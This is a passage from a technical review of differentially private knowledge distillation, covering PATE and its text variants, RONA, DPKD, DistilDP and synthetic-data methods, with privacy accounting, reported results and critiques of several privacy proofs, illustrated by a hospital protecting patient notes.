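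If the hospital let outsiders query the teachers directly, the privacy loss would grow with every query. The student instead makes a fixed number of queries during training, and anyone can then use it without limit because post-processing adds no privacy loss. To keep the number of queries low, the student also learns from public inputs that it never asks the teachers to label. On MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, the student had 9,000 images and requested labels for 100. It reached 98.0% accuracy at $\varepsilon=2.04$, compared with 99.2% for a model trained on all the data without noise. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, it reached 90.7% with 1,000 labels at $\varepsilon=8.19$, compared with 92.8% for the model trained without noise. The individual teachers averaged about 84% on MNIST and 83% on SVHN, because each had trained on a 250th of the data.

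### Why agreement makes an answer cheap

100 answers at $\varepsilon=0.1$ each add up to $\varepsilon=10$, and a tighter composition rule lowers this to 5.8. The MNIST figure is only 2.04 because Papernot and colleagues also take into account how the teachers voted. If 210 of the 250 teachers vote for pneumonia, the noise will almost never change the winner, with or without the one vote that Mrs A's note could affect, so the answer reveals almost nothing about her. If the vote is 110 to 100, a single vote shifts the odds noticeably.

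To turn this into a number, they first bound the probability $q$ that any label other than the most popular one, $j^*$, wins:

$$q\le\sum_{j\ne j^*}\frac{2+\gamma\,(n_{j^*}-n_j)}{4\exp\big(\gamma\,(n_{j^*}-n_j)\big)}$$

They then use the accounting method that Abadi and colleagues developed for DP-SGD. For each whole number $l$ from 1 to 8, an answer has a cost

$$\alpha(l)=\min\Big\{2\gamma^2l(l+1),\;\ln\Big[(1-q)\Big(\tfrac{1-q}{1-e^{2\gamma}q}\Big)^{l}+q\,e^{2\gamma l}\Big]\Big\}$$

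The left-hand bound holds for any vote, while the right-hand one applies only when $q$ is below 0.475 at this noise level. It shrinks towards zero as $q$ does. The values of $\alpha(l)$ add up over all answers, and the final $\varepsilon$ is the smallest value of $\big(\sum\alpha(l)+\ln(1/\delta)\big)/l$ over the eight choices of $l$.

With noise of scale 20 and $\delta=10^{-5}$, the formulas give these totals if every question splits the teachers in the same way:

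| Votes for the three diagnoses | Bound on $q$ | $\varepsilon$ for 100 answers | $\varepsilon$ for 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 210, 30, 10 | 0.05% | 1.45 | 1.56 |
| 110, 100, 40 | 42% | 5.3 | 20.8 |

When the teachers agree, 900 extra answers add only 0.11, because nearly all of the 1.45 comes from the $\ln(1/\delta)$ term.

Under this accounting, $\varepsilon$ depends on the private votes, so publishing its exact value leaks a little private information. Papernot and colleagues describe how to add noise to $\varepsilon$, but the values they report don't include it. They put the scale of this noise at under 0.5 for MNIST and under 1.0 for SVHN.

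*Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (Papernot, Song and colleagues, 2018) uses the link between teacher agreement and privacy loss to decide which questions the teachers should answer. The hospital adds noise to the highest vote count and checks whether the result passes a threshold, typically 60% to 80% of the number of teachers. If it fails, the student gets no label. The check also uses some of the privacy budget, but its noise can be much larger than the noise added to the answer. Refusing these questions loses little, since teachers who disagree are often wrong. The paper also replaces Laplace noise with Gaussian noise, which produces extreme values less often. On SVHN, the student received 3,098 answers and reached 91.6% accuracy at $\varepsilon=4.96$, while the original method used $\varepsilon=8.19$ for 1,000 answers.

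A harder test used 65 million images of printed characters in 150 classes, with 5,000 teachers. One version, which also skipped questions the student could already answer, reached 73.2% accuracy at $\varepsilon=0.84$, compared with 82.2% without privacy. A standard composition rule that ignores the votes would have put the same run at $\varepsilon=10.14$, so the low $\varepsilon$ depends almost entirely on agreement among the teachers. The researchers suspect that rare and mislabelled characters account for much of the lost accuracy, partly because teachers agree less on unusual inputs. A hospital could expect the same problem with rare diseases.

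### Why voting fails for text

A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, which causes three problems for PATE. One is that the teachers' votes are split among many tokens. *Hot PATE* (Cohen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2023) points out that if $r$ answers are equally good, each gets about $n/r$ of the $n$ votes. With 250 teachers and 25 equally good next words, each word gets about ten votes, fewer than the average size of the noise.

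The noise also does more harm as the list of options grows, because the hospital has to add it to every count. With noise of scale 20 on 50,000 counts, the largest single draw is typically about 200, so a word with fewer than 200 votes would usually lose to some irrelevant word. Finally, every token is a separate question, so labelling one 200-word note takes more than 200 answers.

Tian, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SeqPATE*, changed the method in four ways to deal with this. First, a public language model, GPT-2, completes public sentence openings, so the teachers never have to write a sentence together. They only predict the next word at each position in a finished sentence. Second, the $M$ teachers do not vote. The method averages their full distributions over the next word after context $c$ and adds Gaussian noise:

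$$p_{\text{agg}}(\cdot\mid c)\;\propto\;\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(p_m(\cdot\mid c)+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)\big)$$

One record can change only one teacher's distribution. Two probability distributions are at most $\sqrt2$ apart in Euclidean distance, so the noise has to hide a change of at most $\sqrt2$ in the sum of the teachers' distributions.

Third, the method discards every word that the student itself considers unlikely, which removes most of the noisy entries. This filter costs no budget because it depends only on the student. Fourth, the student asks the teachers only about positions where it ranks GPT-2's word low. For a position with GPT-2's word $w$, the student's loss is

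$$\mathcal L=-\log p_\theta(w\mid c)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{agg}}\,\|\,p_\theta\big)$$

where $p_\theta$ is the student's distribution and $\lambda=20$. Where the student doesn't ask, it trains on the first term alone.

Tian and colleagues fine-tuned 2,000 GPT-2 teachers on a million customer-service messages about flight bookings and, in a separate test, on two million sentences from the European Parliament. At $\varepsilon=3$, the perplexities were as follows.

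| Model | Flight bookings | European Parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the private text without noise | 3.88 | 23.25 |
| SeqPATE | 8.00 | 33.92 |
| Best DP-SGD baseline | 11.17 | 35.77 |
| Public GPT-2, trained further on its own completions | 19.39 | 45.40 |

Replacing averaging with voting raised SeqPATE's perplexity on the bookings from 8.00 to 11.96, worse than DP-SGD's. SeqPATE beat DP-SGD for $\varepsilon$ up to 10 but not above it. With little noise, DP-SGD approaches ordinary training on the private text, while SeqPATE still loses some knowledge in the transfer from the teachers to the student.

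The design also assumes that the openings of sentences are harmless. That may be true of an airline agent's questions, but a hospital note often opens with the patient's name, age and complaint, so the hospital would need openings from another source.

SeqPATE has an advantage for patients with many notes. Its privacy analysis already allows one teacher to change completely, so the hospital can put all of a patient's notes in one shard and get the same $\varepsilon$ for the whole patient as for a single note. When DP-SGD protects single notes, a patient's guarantee weakens with each extra note. Tian and colleagues assigned text by user, and 96.6% of users ended up with a single teacher.

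Cohen and colleagues keep the voting but coordinate the teachers' choices. For each token $j$ in the vocabulary, the method draws one random number $u_j$ from an exponential distribution and shares it with all teachers. Teacher $i$ then votes for the token with the largest $p^{(i)}_j/u_j$. Each teacher still picks each token with the same probability as if it sampled independently, but teachers with similar distributions tend to pick the same token. In the example with 25 equally good words, 250 identical teachers would all vote for one random word instead of giving ten votes to each. If two teachers' distributions differ by a total variation distance $d$ (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability), they agree with probability $(1-d)/(1+d)$, which is 67% for $d=0.2$. One record still changes only one vote, so the same privacy analysis applies.

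The teachers in this design can be copies of one large model, each with a different shard of private examples in its prompt, which avoids training thousands of models. Cohen and colleagues report that their method reduces privacy loss by orders of magnitude compared with ordinary PATE at the same quality. The method still returns nothing when the teachers' answers have nothing in common, for example when a prompt asks for a patient's identity number.

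### One teacher instead of many: RONA

PATE's student can be small, but PATE was not designed for compression, and a student that receives only the winning label misses the information in soft labels. *Private Model Compression via Knowledge Distillation* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2018) presented RONA as the first method to compress models by distillation with a meaningful privacy guarantee. RONA was intended for a company that trains a large model on its users' data and wants to put a small one on phones.

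RONA trains a single large teacher without noise on private and public images, and a student on only the public ones. The student first learns to reproduce the output of one of the teacher's middle layers. It then alternates between training on the true labels of the public images, which uses no privacy budget, and training on the teacher's soft labels.

RONA adds noise to the losses that compare the student with the teacher, rather than directly to the teacher's hidden representations or outputs. For each batch of 512 images, it scales the loss down to a limit $B$ if the loss is larger, then adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma B$. Each batch therefore counts as one question to the teacher. To set $B$ without using private data, Wang and colleagues train a second teacher only on public images and use the student's average loss against it.

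RONA also reduces the number of questions by choosing which public images to ask about. To cover these images evenly, it starts from a random one and repeatedly adds the one furthest from all those already chosen, as measured by the KL divergence between the student's predictions. With a fifth of the public images, the student did nearly as well as with more.

In the compression tests, Wang and colleagues treated a random 80% of each training set as public. The times are for processing 100 images on a Huawei phone.

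| Dataset | $\varepsilon$ | Parameters, teacher to student | Accuracy, teacher to student | Time, teacher to student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 9.60 | 155,000 to 9,900 | 99.5% to 99.3% | 0.76 s to 0.07 s |
| SVHN | 9.83 | 1.41 million to 0.07 million | 96.4% to 95.4% | 7.34 s to 0.39 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.59 | 3.12 million to 0.52 million | 86.4% to 84.6% | 13.92 s to 3.10 s |

These students are 6 to 20 times smaller than their teachers and lose less than two percentage points of accuracy. But they had the true labels of most of the training set, so the table doesn't show how much they learned from the private images. In a test that does show this, Wang and colleagues made every 6 and 9 in MNIST private, so the student never saw either digit. It got none of them right without the teacher, but with the teacher it got 10% right at $\varepsilon=5.2$, 47% at $\varepsilon=8.7$ and 53% at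 $\varepsilon=29.8$. Knowledge that exists only in the private data was therefore hard to transfer without weakening the privacy guarantee.

RONA's privacy guarantee is also in doubt. The published pseudocode adds noise to the loss and then computes the gradient. The noise does not depend on the student's weights, so it disappears from the gradient, and the student's updates would contain the teacher's signal without any noise. The code may handle this differently, but Wang and colleagues omit the proof for lack of space, so it is worth checking the code before relying on these values of $\varepsilon$.

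### A generator instead of public inputs: model transcription

Liu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Model Transcription with Differentially Private Synthetic Distillation*, remove the need for public inputs. Their method starts from a teacher that someone has already trained without noise, and needs neither the teacher's training data nor any other real images. Each round has four steps:

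1. A generator, a network that turns random numbers into images, produces a batch of synthetic images.
2. The teacher and the student both classify them.
3. The method adds noise to the teacher's signal and makes a noisy label for each image.
4. The student trains on the noisy labels, and the generator trains to produce images that the student classifies confidently, that cover all classes evenly and that strongly activate the student's internal features.

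In the last step, the student serves as a discriminator, the network that evaluates a generator's output. Using the teacher instead raised the student's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, from 90.1% to 91.2%, but the generator would then learn from the teacher without noise and lose its privacy guarantee.

The method can make noisy labels in two ways. In "data-sensitive" mode, it computes how the student's output should change to match the teacher's, scales this gradient to a fixed length $\beta$, adds Gaussian noise and shifts the student's output by the result. In "label-sensitive" mode, it keeps the teacher's label with probability $e^{\varepsilon}/(e^{\varepsilon}+c-1)$, where $c$ is the number of classes, and otherwise replaces it with another label.

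In data-sensitive mode, the student reached 96.0% accuracy on MNIST at a reported $\varepsilon=1$, compared with 99.2% for the teacher. On Fashion-MNIST, it reached 84.0% at $\varepsilon=1$ and 90.1% at $\varepsilon=10$, compared with 91.0% for the teacher. On a set of chest X-rays, it reached 74.1% at $\varepsilon=1$ and 81.7% at $\varepsilon=10$. Large images with many classes were harder. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the best student reached 47.3% at $\varepsilon=1$, compared with about 69.5% for the teacher.

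The coverage of the reported $\varepsilon$ is less clear. The proof for data-sensitive mode defines neighbouring inputs as differing in the gradient for one synthetic image, rather than in one private record. It then adds up the privacy loss over all 51,200 synthetic images in a run. The bound for each image holds however much the teacher changes, so the total would also cover any private record. But the proof assumes noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, while the algorithm's equation has $\sigma\beta$, which is at least 200 times smaller. For a ten-class task with the paper's settings ($\sigma=100$, $\beta=0.005$), the theorem's formula gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.3 with the noise in the proof and about 170 with the noise in the equation. The paper uses these settings for $\varepsilon$ values between 1 and 10.

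In label-sensitive mode, $\varepsilon$ protects one label on one synthetic image. Removing Mrs A's record could change the teacher, and with it the labels of many synthetic images. MNIST needed about 50,000 such images, so simple composition would give a bound of up to $50{,}000\,\varepsilon$ for her record, which is no protection. This mode's $\varepsilon=1$ is therefore not a guarantee for a hospital's patients.

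### PATE compared with noisy training

Of these methods, PATE has the soundest guarantee, and its noise does not depend on the size of the student, whereas the total noise in DP-SGD grows with the number of weights. But PATE needs enough records to train many teachers. With 5,000 teachers, as in the 150-class test, the hospital would have ten notes for each. PATE also needs public inputs from a similar domain, as *Private Text Generation by Seeding Large Language Model Prompts* (2025) points out. The hospital's own unlabelled notes would not work, because the student would be trained on them without noise. Flemings and Annavaram avoid the need for public inputs by having a privately trained teacher write the student's text.

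Mireshghallah and colleagues set PATE aside as weaker than DP-SGD on complex data. Later evidence only partly contradicts them. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) cites a finding by Uniyal and colleagues that PATE performs better than DP-SGD at the same privacy budget. But that comparison, *DP-SGD vs PATE* (2021), used MNIST and SVHN, two sets of simple images with ten classes each. SeqPATE's results are stronger evidence because they come from language models and the DP-SGD baselines also had the public data. They support PATE for text when $\varepsilon$ is 10 or less and harmless sentence openings are available. Hot PATE's reported gains are over ordinary PATE, so they do not show how it compares with DP-SGD.

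## Training both teacher and student with noise

PATE needs public inputs that resemble the private ones. A hospital without such inputs must train its student on its private patient notes, normally with DP-SGD. The teacher usually learned from the same notes, so its outputs can leak information about them too. In 2022, Mireshghallah and colleagues proposed training both models with noise and tested what the student gains from distillation.

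### Why noise on the student is not enough

Using DP-SGD only on the student does not protect the notes used to train a teacher without noise, because one note can change the teacher's soft labels for all the others.

Suppose the student trains on groups of $L$ notes, and removing Mrs A's note slightly changes the soft labels for all of them. Each clipped gradient has length at most $C$ before and after the change, so it can move by up to $2C$. If Mrs A's own note is in the group, it adds up to $C$ more, so the sum can change by as much as $(2L+1)C$. With the groups of 1,024 examples that Mireshghallah and colleagues used, that is $2{,}049\,C$, but the noise is only large enough to hide a change of $C$.

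Even tiny changes can add up. Suppose $C=1$ and Mrs A's note shifts each of the 1,024 gradients by 0.01 in the same direction. The sum then shifts by about 10. One of the noise levels in the 2022 experiments was 0.84, so the shift would be about 12 times the standard deviation of the noise, and easy to detect. In practice many of the shifts would probably cancel out, but nobody can prove how many. The privacy benefit of random sampling also disappears, because it depends on leaving Mrs A's note out of most DP-SGD steps, and her note now influences every step through the teacher.

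The same bound appears in contrastive learning, which trains a model to place matching items, such as a picture and its caption, close together and other items further apart. Each record's loss depends on the rest of the batch, so one record can change every gradient. In *Differentially Private Contrastive Learning via Bounding Group-level Contribution*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) divide the batch into small groups, compare records only within a group and clip each group's gradient separately, so that one record affects only one group. This would not help with distillation, because every group would get its soft labels from the same teacher.

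### The DPKD algorithm

Mireshghallah and colleagues make the teacher private as well. Their algorithm, DPKD (differentially private knowledge distillation), has five steps:

1. Divide the budget $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ into three parts: $(\varepsilon_1,\delta_1)$ for the teacher, $(\varepsilon_2,\delta_2)$ for the student's starting weights and $(\varepsilon_3,\delta_3)$ for the student's training.
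2. Train the teacher on the private data with DP-SGD, using the first part.
3. Choose the student's starting weights, using the second part if this choice depends on the private data. Random weights and weights from a public model cost nothing, so $\varepsilon_2=0$.
4. Train the student on the same private data with DP-SGD, using the third part. The loss is the cross-entropy with the true label plus $\lambda$ times the cross-entropy with the teacher's soft label.
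5. Release the student.

Mireshghallah and colleagues omit the proof, but it follows from a standard composition rule given in *An Improved Private Mechanism for Small Databases* (2015). The rule applies when a second algorithm uses both the private data and the first algorithm's output. It requires the first algorithm to be private, and the second to be private for every fixed output of the first.

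DPKD meets both conditions. DP-SGD makes the teacher private. Once the teacher is fixed, the soft label for a note depends only on that note, so removing Mrs A's note affects no gradient but her own, and the usual analysis of DP-SGD applies to the student. Leaving out $\delta$ and assuming that $\varepsilon_2=0$, the probability of getting teacher $a$ and student $b$ is

$$\Pr[a\mid D]\,\Pr[b\mid a,D]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon_1}\Pr[a\mid D']\cdot e^{\varepsilon_3}\Pr[b\mid a,D']\;=\;e^{\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_3}\Pr[a,b\mid D']$$

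Summing over all possible teachers gives the same bound for the student alone. If the teacher were trained without noise, the second condition would still hold, but neither $\varepsilon_1$ nor the total would be finite.

The inequality covers the teacher and student together, so the hospital could release both models under the same privacy budget. This makes DPKD more attractive to a hospital that also wants to use the large model. The paper defines neighbouring datasets as differing in one user's data, but DP-SGD clips each example separately, so the guarantee covers a whole patient only if each patient supplies one note.

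### What splitting the budget costs

Teacher and student training use the same notes, so they share one privacy budget. In *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, Steinke (2022) compares this to dividing up money, since giving one stage more of the budget makes it more accurate but leaves less for the others.

The cost of the split depends on how the hospital adds up the losses. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, describe the privacy loss from Gaussian noise with a single number, $\mu$. If one record can change a result by at most $\Delta$, noise with standard deviation $\Delta/\mu$ gives a loss of $\mu$. Detecting the record is then at least as hard as looking at one random number and telling whether it came from a bell curve centred on 0 or one centred on $\mu$, both with standard deviation 1. The losses of two stages combine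 as

$$\mu=\sqrt{\mu_1^2+\mu_2^2}$$

With an even split, each stage gets $\mu/\sqrt2$ and needs $\sqrt2$ times as much noise, or about 41% more. The noise doesn't double because it is independent in the two stages, so an attacker who combines two equally noisy signals gets one that is only $\sqrt2$ times as clear.

The table applies this to a total budget of $\varepsilon=4$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, using Dong and colleagues' exact conversion from $\mu$ to $\varepsilon$.

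| How the hospital uses the budget | Noise per stage, as a multiple of $\Delta$ | Extra noise |
|---|---|---|
| One stage uses all of it | 1.08 | |
| Two equal stages, combined with the formula above | 1.53 | 41% |
| Two stages with $\varepsilon=2$ and $\delta=5\times10^{-6}$ each, simply added | 2.07 | 91% |

In the second row, each stage would satisfy about $\varepsilon=2.7$ on its own, but the two together satisfy $\varepsilon=4$, which is less than the sum of 5.4. The budget can also be split unevenly. If the student gets three quarters of $\mu^2$, its noise is only 15% higher than if it had the whole budget, while the teacher's noise is double what it would be with the whole budget.

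These figures are for a single noisy release per stage. DP-SGD adds noise thousands of times, and Mireshghallah and colleagues calculated the total privacy loss numerically. They used the same noise level for both models and split the training time instead. On three of their four tasks, the teacher trained for 25 passes over the data and the student for 50, a ratio that they did not tune. Compared with a version in which the teacher used none of the privacy budget, the student needed 5% to 13% more noise for the same length of training, depending on the task. The formula would predict more than 20%. A likely reason is that, with random sampling and this little noise, a slight increase in noise greatly reduces the privacy loss of each step.

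A hospital could avoid splitting the privacy budget by training the teacher on half of its patients and the student on the other half, each with noise and the full $\varepsilon$, but each model would then have only half the data. DPKD uses the same data for both.

### What the soft labels added

The experiments used a 12-layer BERT as the teacher and a 6-layer version as the student. The four tasks come from GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. In MNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In QQP it decides whether two questions mean the same thing, in QNLI whether a sentence answers a question, and in SST-2 whether a film review is positive.

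For each choice of starting weights, Mireshghallah and colleagues trained one student with DPKD and another with DP-SGD on the true labels alone. They also tested DistilBERT, a public 6-layer model distilled from BERT on public text. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the four tasks. The full BERT, trained with the whole privacy budget, scored 85.2 at $\varepsilon=4$ and 82.3 at $\varepsilon=1$.

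| Student's starting weights | True labels only, $\varepsilon=4$ | DPKD, $\varepsilon=4$ | True labels only, $\varepsilon=1$ | DPKD, $\varepsilon=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 64.5 | 62.9 | 57.7 | 55.4 |
| Six layers of public BERT | 80.0 | 80.3 | 76.4 | 76.1 |
| Six layers of the private teacher | 79.7 | 80.0 | 75.9 | 76.4 |
| DistilBERT | 81.9 | 81.5 | 79.3 | 78.5 |

The preprint reports the same accuracies for the larger budget but gives that budget as $\varepsilon<4.25$. It sets $\delta$ to $1/(10N)$, where $N$ is the number of training examples, while the published version sets $\delta$ to $1/N$. The published $\varepsilon$ is slightly lower only because the published $\delta$ is larger, and that $\delta$ is larger than usually recommended.

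The starting weights mattered far more than the soft labels. At $\varepsilon=4$, a student with random weights scored 20.7 points below the full BERT. Starting from six public BERT layers closed 15.5 points of that gap, and starting from DistilBERT closed 17.4. Distillation changed the average by between $-1.6$ and $+0.3$ points, and it made the student with random weights worse. At $\varepsilon=1$, both students with random weights scored 51% or 52% on SST-2, about the same as guessing.

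Copying layers also passes knowledge from teacher to student, because the copied layers already encode much of what BERT learned about language from public text. A student with random weights has to learn all of that from noisy gradients. Clipping limits how much soft labels can contribute, because it caps the length of each example's gradient at $C$, however much information the label contains.

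### Copying layers without using budget

Copying six layers from the public BERT into the student uses no privacy budget, because the public model was not trained on the private data. Copying them from the private teacher uses no additional budget either, because the teacher was trained with DP-SGD and copying its weights is post-processing. The student inherits the $\varepsilon_1$ that the hospital already used to train the teacher.

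This works only if the choice of layers doesn't depend on the notes. Mireshghallah and colleagues took their choice of layers from DistilBERT's developers. If the hospital instead tried several sets of layers and kept the one that scored best on its notes, it would have to use part of $\varepsilon_2$ for that choice. If the teacher were trained without noise, a student that started from its layers would have no privacy guarantee.

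The private teacher's layers were no better than the public ones, which surprised the researchers. Perhaps a student benefits most from general knowledge of language, which both sets of layers contain. At $\varepsilon=4$, the simplest method, cutting the public BERT in half and training it with DP-SGD, scored 80.0, the same as the student that took both its layers and its soft labels from the private teacher.

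### Better teachers

A private teacher is trained with noise, so its soft labels may be poor. To test this, Mireshghallah and colleagues replaced the private teacher with two other teachers, using students that started from public BERT layers.

| Teacher | Student at $\varepsilon=4$ | Student at $\varepsilon=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| BERT trained with noise | 80.3 | 76.1 |
| BERT-large (a bigger model) trained with noise | 79.5 | 75.9 |
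| BERT trained without noise | 81.1 | 77.7 |

The students in the last row are not private. Their scores show that a hospital would gain only modestly if it found a way to use a noise-free teacher safely. At $\varepsilon=4$, the student of the noise-free teacher scored 4.1 points below the full BERT and 0.8 below a DistilBERT trained on the true labels alone. Giving the student a better starting point improved its score more than giving it a better teacher.

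The gain from the noise-free teacher rose from 0.8 to 1.6 points as $\varepsilon$ fell from 4 to 1. The claim by Mireshghallah and colleagues that DPKD comes within 0.8 points of distillation from such a teacher therefore holds only at $\varepsilon = 4$. They also did not train a 6-layer student without noise, so their experiments can't separate the effects of noise and size. Some of the five-point gap between teacher and student might come from the student having half as many layers.

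### Limits of the method and limits of the 2022 tests

One of Flemings and Annavaram's three objections to DPKD is that training the student with DP-SGD adds an error that, in the worst case, grows with the number of the student's parameters. This worst case seems to be a poor predictor for models that start from public weights. Mireshghallah and colleagues cite earlier studies in which larger pre-trained models did better than smaller ones under private fine-tuning, the opposite of what researchers had seen when training from scratch.

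Their other two objections apply to any version of the method. When $\varepsilon$ is small, splitting it can leave the student with too little useful signal, which fits the wider gap at $\varepsilon=1$. A second DP-SGD run also takes more time and memory. In the 2022 experiments, the total number of passes stayed the same, but a third or more of them were on a model twice the student's size, and the teacher also labeled the student's data.

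The small benefit from soft labels may partly reflect the choice of tasks. Three of the four tasks have only two possible answers, so a soft label adds a single number to the true label. MNLI has three answers, and it was the only task where distillation helped consistently. Among students with copied layers, DPKD raised MNLI accuracy in all four comparisons, by about one point on average. A language model's soft label covers tens of thousands of tokens and could carry much more information, but there is little evidence that this leads to a large gain. *DP-OPD* (Khadem, Mousavi and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on text generation and found that DPKD did only slightly better than noisy training without a teacher.

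The gap between teacher and student also varies with the models and the task. In *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models* (2025), 1-billion-parameter students matched privately trained 3-billion-parameter teachers at assigning diagnosis codes, a task close to the hospital's. Performance was measured by micro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of assigned codes that are correct with the share of correct codes that the model finds. At $\varepsilon=2$ the student scored 0.217 and the teacher 0.218, and at $\varepsilon=6$ the student scored 0.330 and the teacher 0.321. These scores are low, so the teachers were not hard to match.

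Good starting weights are also easier to get than they were in 2022. Mireshghallah and colleagues turned to pruning partly because they considered it too expensive to pre-train a new student for every model size and shape a device might need. A hospital can now often download a public model of about the right size and prepare it further before using any private data.

Ngong, Near and Mireshghallah (2024), in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Model Initialization and Self-Distillation*, tested this kind of preparation for summarising and paraphrasing. A small public model, GPT-2 or its biomedical counterpart BioGPT, generates pairs of texts, and filters remove pairs that are ungrammatical or inconsistent. The main model, T5-large, trains on the remaining pairs and then on the private data, with DP-SGD at $\varepsilon=8$. Finally, it generates new pairs and trains on those without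 noise, which the post-processing property of differential privacy allows. A language model used as a judge rated the results above those of plain DP-SGD in 78% of cases. That figure reflects both the better initialization and the final round of training, so it doesn't show how much the initialization contributed. The method leaves T5-large at its original size, but a hospital could prepare a smaller model in the same way, using synthetic medical text.

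## Adding noise to only one of the two models

DPKD runs DP-SGD twice on the same notes, once for the teacher and once for the student, so the two runs must share one privacy budget. Two later methods need only one noisy run. DistilDP (Flemings and Annavaram, 2024) trains the teacher with noise, then trains the student without noise on text the teacher generates. DP-OPD (Khadem et al., April 2026) trains the student with noise and uses a teacher that was not trained on the private data.

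### DistilDP: noise only in the teacher

DistilDP relies on control codes, short labels in front of a text that tell a language model what kind of text to write. For reviews from the website Yelp, a code gives the type of business and the number of stars. The hospital's codes might name the ward and the main diagnosis. The method has four steps:

1. Put each note's code in front of the note.
2. Fine-tune the teacher, a public language model, on these notes with DP-SGD, using the whole budget $(\varepsilon,\delta)$.
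3. Take the codes from the notes, give them to the teacher one at a time, and let it write a synthetic note for each.
4. Train the student, a smaller public model, on the synthetic notes with an ordinary optimiser, without clipping or noise.

The student's loss in step 4 is the usual weighted sum of a hard-label term and a soft-label term, at a temperature of 1. The hard label is the token the teacher wrote, and the soft label is the teacher's whole distribution at that position. Flemings and Annavaram give the soft term a weight of $\lambda=0.4$. They leave it out for the first few tokens, because the teacher was trained on text that starts with a code and its early predictions lean towards writing one.

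The teacher gets the whole privacy budget because the same model generates the text and supplies the soft labels. Training the student also takes less compute, since it doesn't need DP-SGD. Once the hospital has the teacher, it can train more students of any size without using more of the budget.

### The gap in the privacy proof

The main step of the proof uses post-processing to extend the teacher's $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ guarantee, which comes from DP-SGD, to the synthetic notes, the soft labels and the student. This step fails because DistilDP copies the codes used in step 3 from the private notes. The student can be written as $S=F(T,\tilde C,r)$, where $T$ is the teacher, $\tilde C$ is the list of codes and $r$ stands for random numbers, and post-processing applies only if $\tilde C$ does not depend on the private notes.

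Flemings and Annavaram acknowledge this leak in their proof. They limit the control codes to categories, so the codes contain no text from any record, but they concede that the distribution of categories may be private. They consider the leak small and ignore it, following *Synthetic Text Generation with Differential Privacy* (Yue, Inan and colleagues, 2022), which is also the source of DistilDP's method for control codes.

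Suppose Mrs A is the only patient with porphyria, a rare blood disorder, and the hospital generates one synthetic note for each real one. The teacher then receives the code "porphyria" once if her note is in the data and never if it isn't. Anyone who sees the list of codes can tell whether she was in the data, however much noise was added in training the teacher. The student's weights reflect the list less directly, but the proof doesn't bound how much they reveal.

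The usual fix is to count how often each code occurs, add noise to the counts and draw the codes from the noisy counts. Adding or removing one note changes one count by 1, so Laplace noise with an average size of 10 gives $\varepsilon=0.1$, provided the hospital fixes the list of possible codes in advance. In the Yelp data, 1.9 million reviews fall under 50 codes (ten types of business and five ratings), an average of 38,000 reviews per code, so noise of size 10 makes almost no difference. But if the hospital's 50,000 notes fall under 2,000 combinations of ward and diagnosis, the average count is 25, and the noise would be larger than many of the rare codes' counts. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide to private synthetic data, also lists the option of using every code equally often. This uses no privacy budget, but the synthetic notes then have the wrong mix of diagnoses.

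*ACTG-ARL* (Hu, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) uses a more elaborate repair. A large language model first fills in a fixed table of attributes for each private text, such as the research area and sample size of a scientific abstract. Part of the privacy budget goes to a private algorithm that generates new rows with similar statistics, and the rest goes to fine-tuning a generator with DP-SGD to write a text for each row. Because the new rows are also synthetic, the privacy guarantee covers them. At total budgets of $\varepsilon=1$ and $\varepsilon=4$, the synthetic text resembled the real text more closely than text from earlier methods, including one that used a noisy count of topics.

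This method assumes that the hospital trusts the model that fills in the table, because that model processes the raw texts. Hu and colleagues mostly used Google's Gemini for this, which would mean sending every note to an outside server, but they got similar results with an open model that a well-equipped hospital could run itself. Noise also made the generator worse at following the requested attributes. On scientific abstracts, the generated text matched 66% of them without noise and 53% with it. Further training on synthetic data alone, which uses no additional privacy budget, recovered most of the loss.

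### Synthetic text without soft labels

If $\lambda=0$, the student learns only from the synthetic text. *Training Private and Efficient Language Models with Synthetic Data from LLMs* (Yu, Backurs and colleagues, 2023) proposed this simpler method a year before DistilDP. Private fine-tuning harms large models less than small ones, and a student trained on a large model's synthetic text gains some of that advantage. A student with 4.4 million parameters reached 97% of the performance of its non-private counterpart on medical and conversational text.

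Yu and colleagues describe this as "sampling based" distillation. Each token in the synthetic text is a random draw from the teacher's distribution, and the average loss over many draws is

$$\mathbb E_{w\sim p_T}\big[-\log p_S(w)\big]=\mathrm{CE}(p_T,p_S)$$

which is the loss with soft labels at a temperature of 1. With unlimited synthetic text, then, hard labels would teach the student the same thing as soft labels. With a limited amount, each position shows the student one draw instead of the whole distribution, so it learns more slowly and can overfit.

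Synthetic text alone can work well for classification. Yue and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on Yelp reviews at $\varepsilon=4$ and generated 100,000 synthetic reviews. A classifier trained on these predicted the star rating with 69.4% accuracy. The same classifier reached 70.1% when trained on all 1.9 million real reviews with DP-SGD and 73.3% without privacy. The synthetic reviews can also train any number of other classifiers without using more of the privacy budget, unlike new DP-SGD runs on the real reviews. Yue and colleagues also found that generators trained with noise tend to write shorter texts than the originals, which could matter more for hospital notes than for reviews.

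A privately trained model can also train on its own synthetic text. DPRefine, by Ngong and colleagues, first prepares a model on public synthetic text and uses this kind of self-training in its last phase. There, the model writes from the same public openings as in the preparation, so no private codes enter and the post-processing argument applies in full. The same step could follow the training of a small student.

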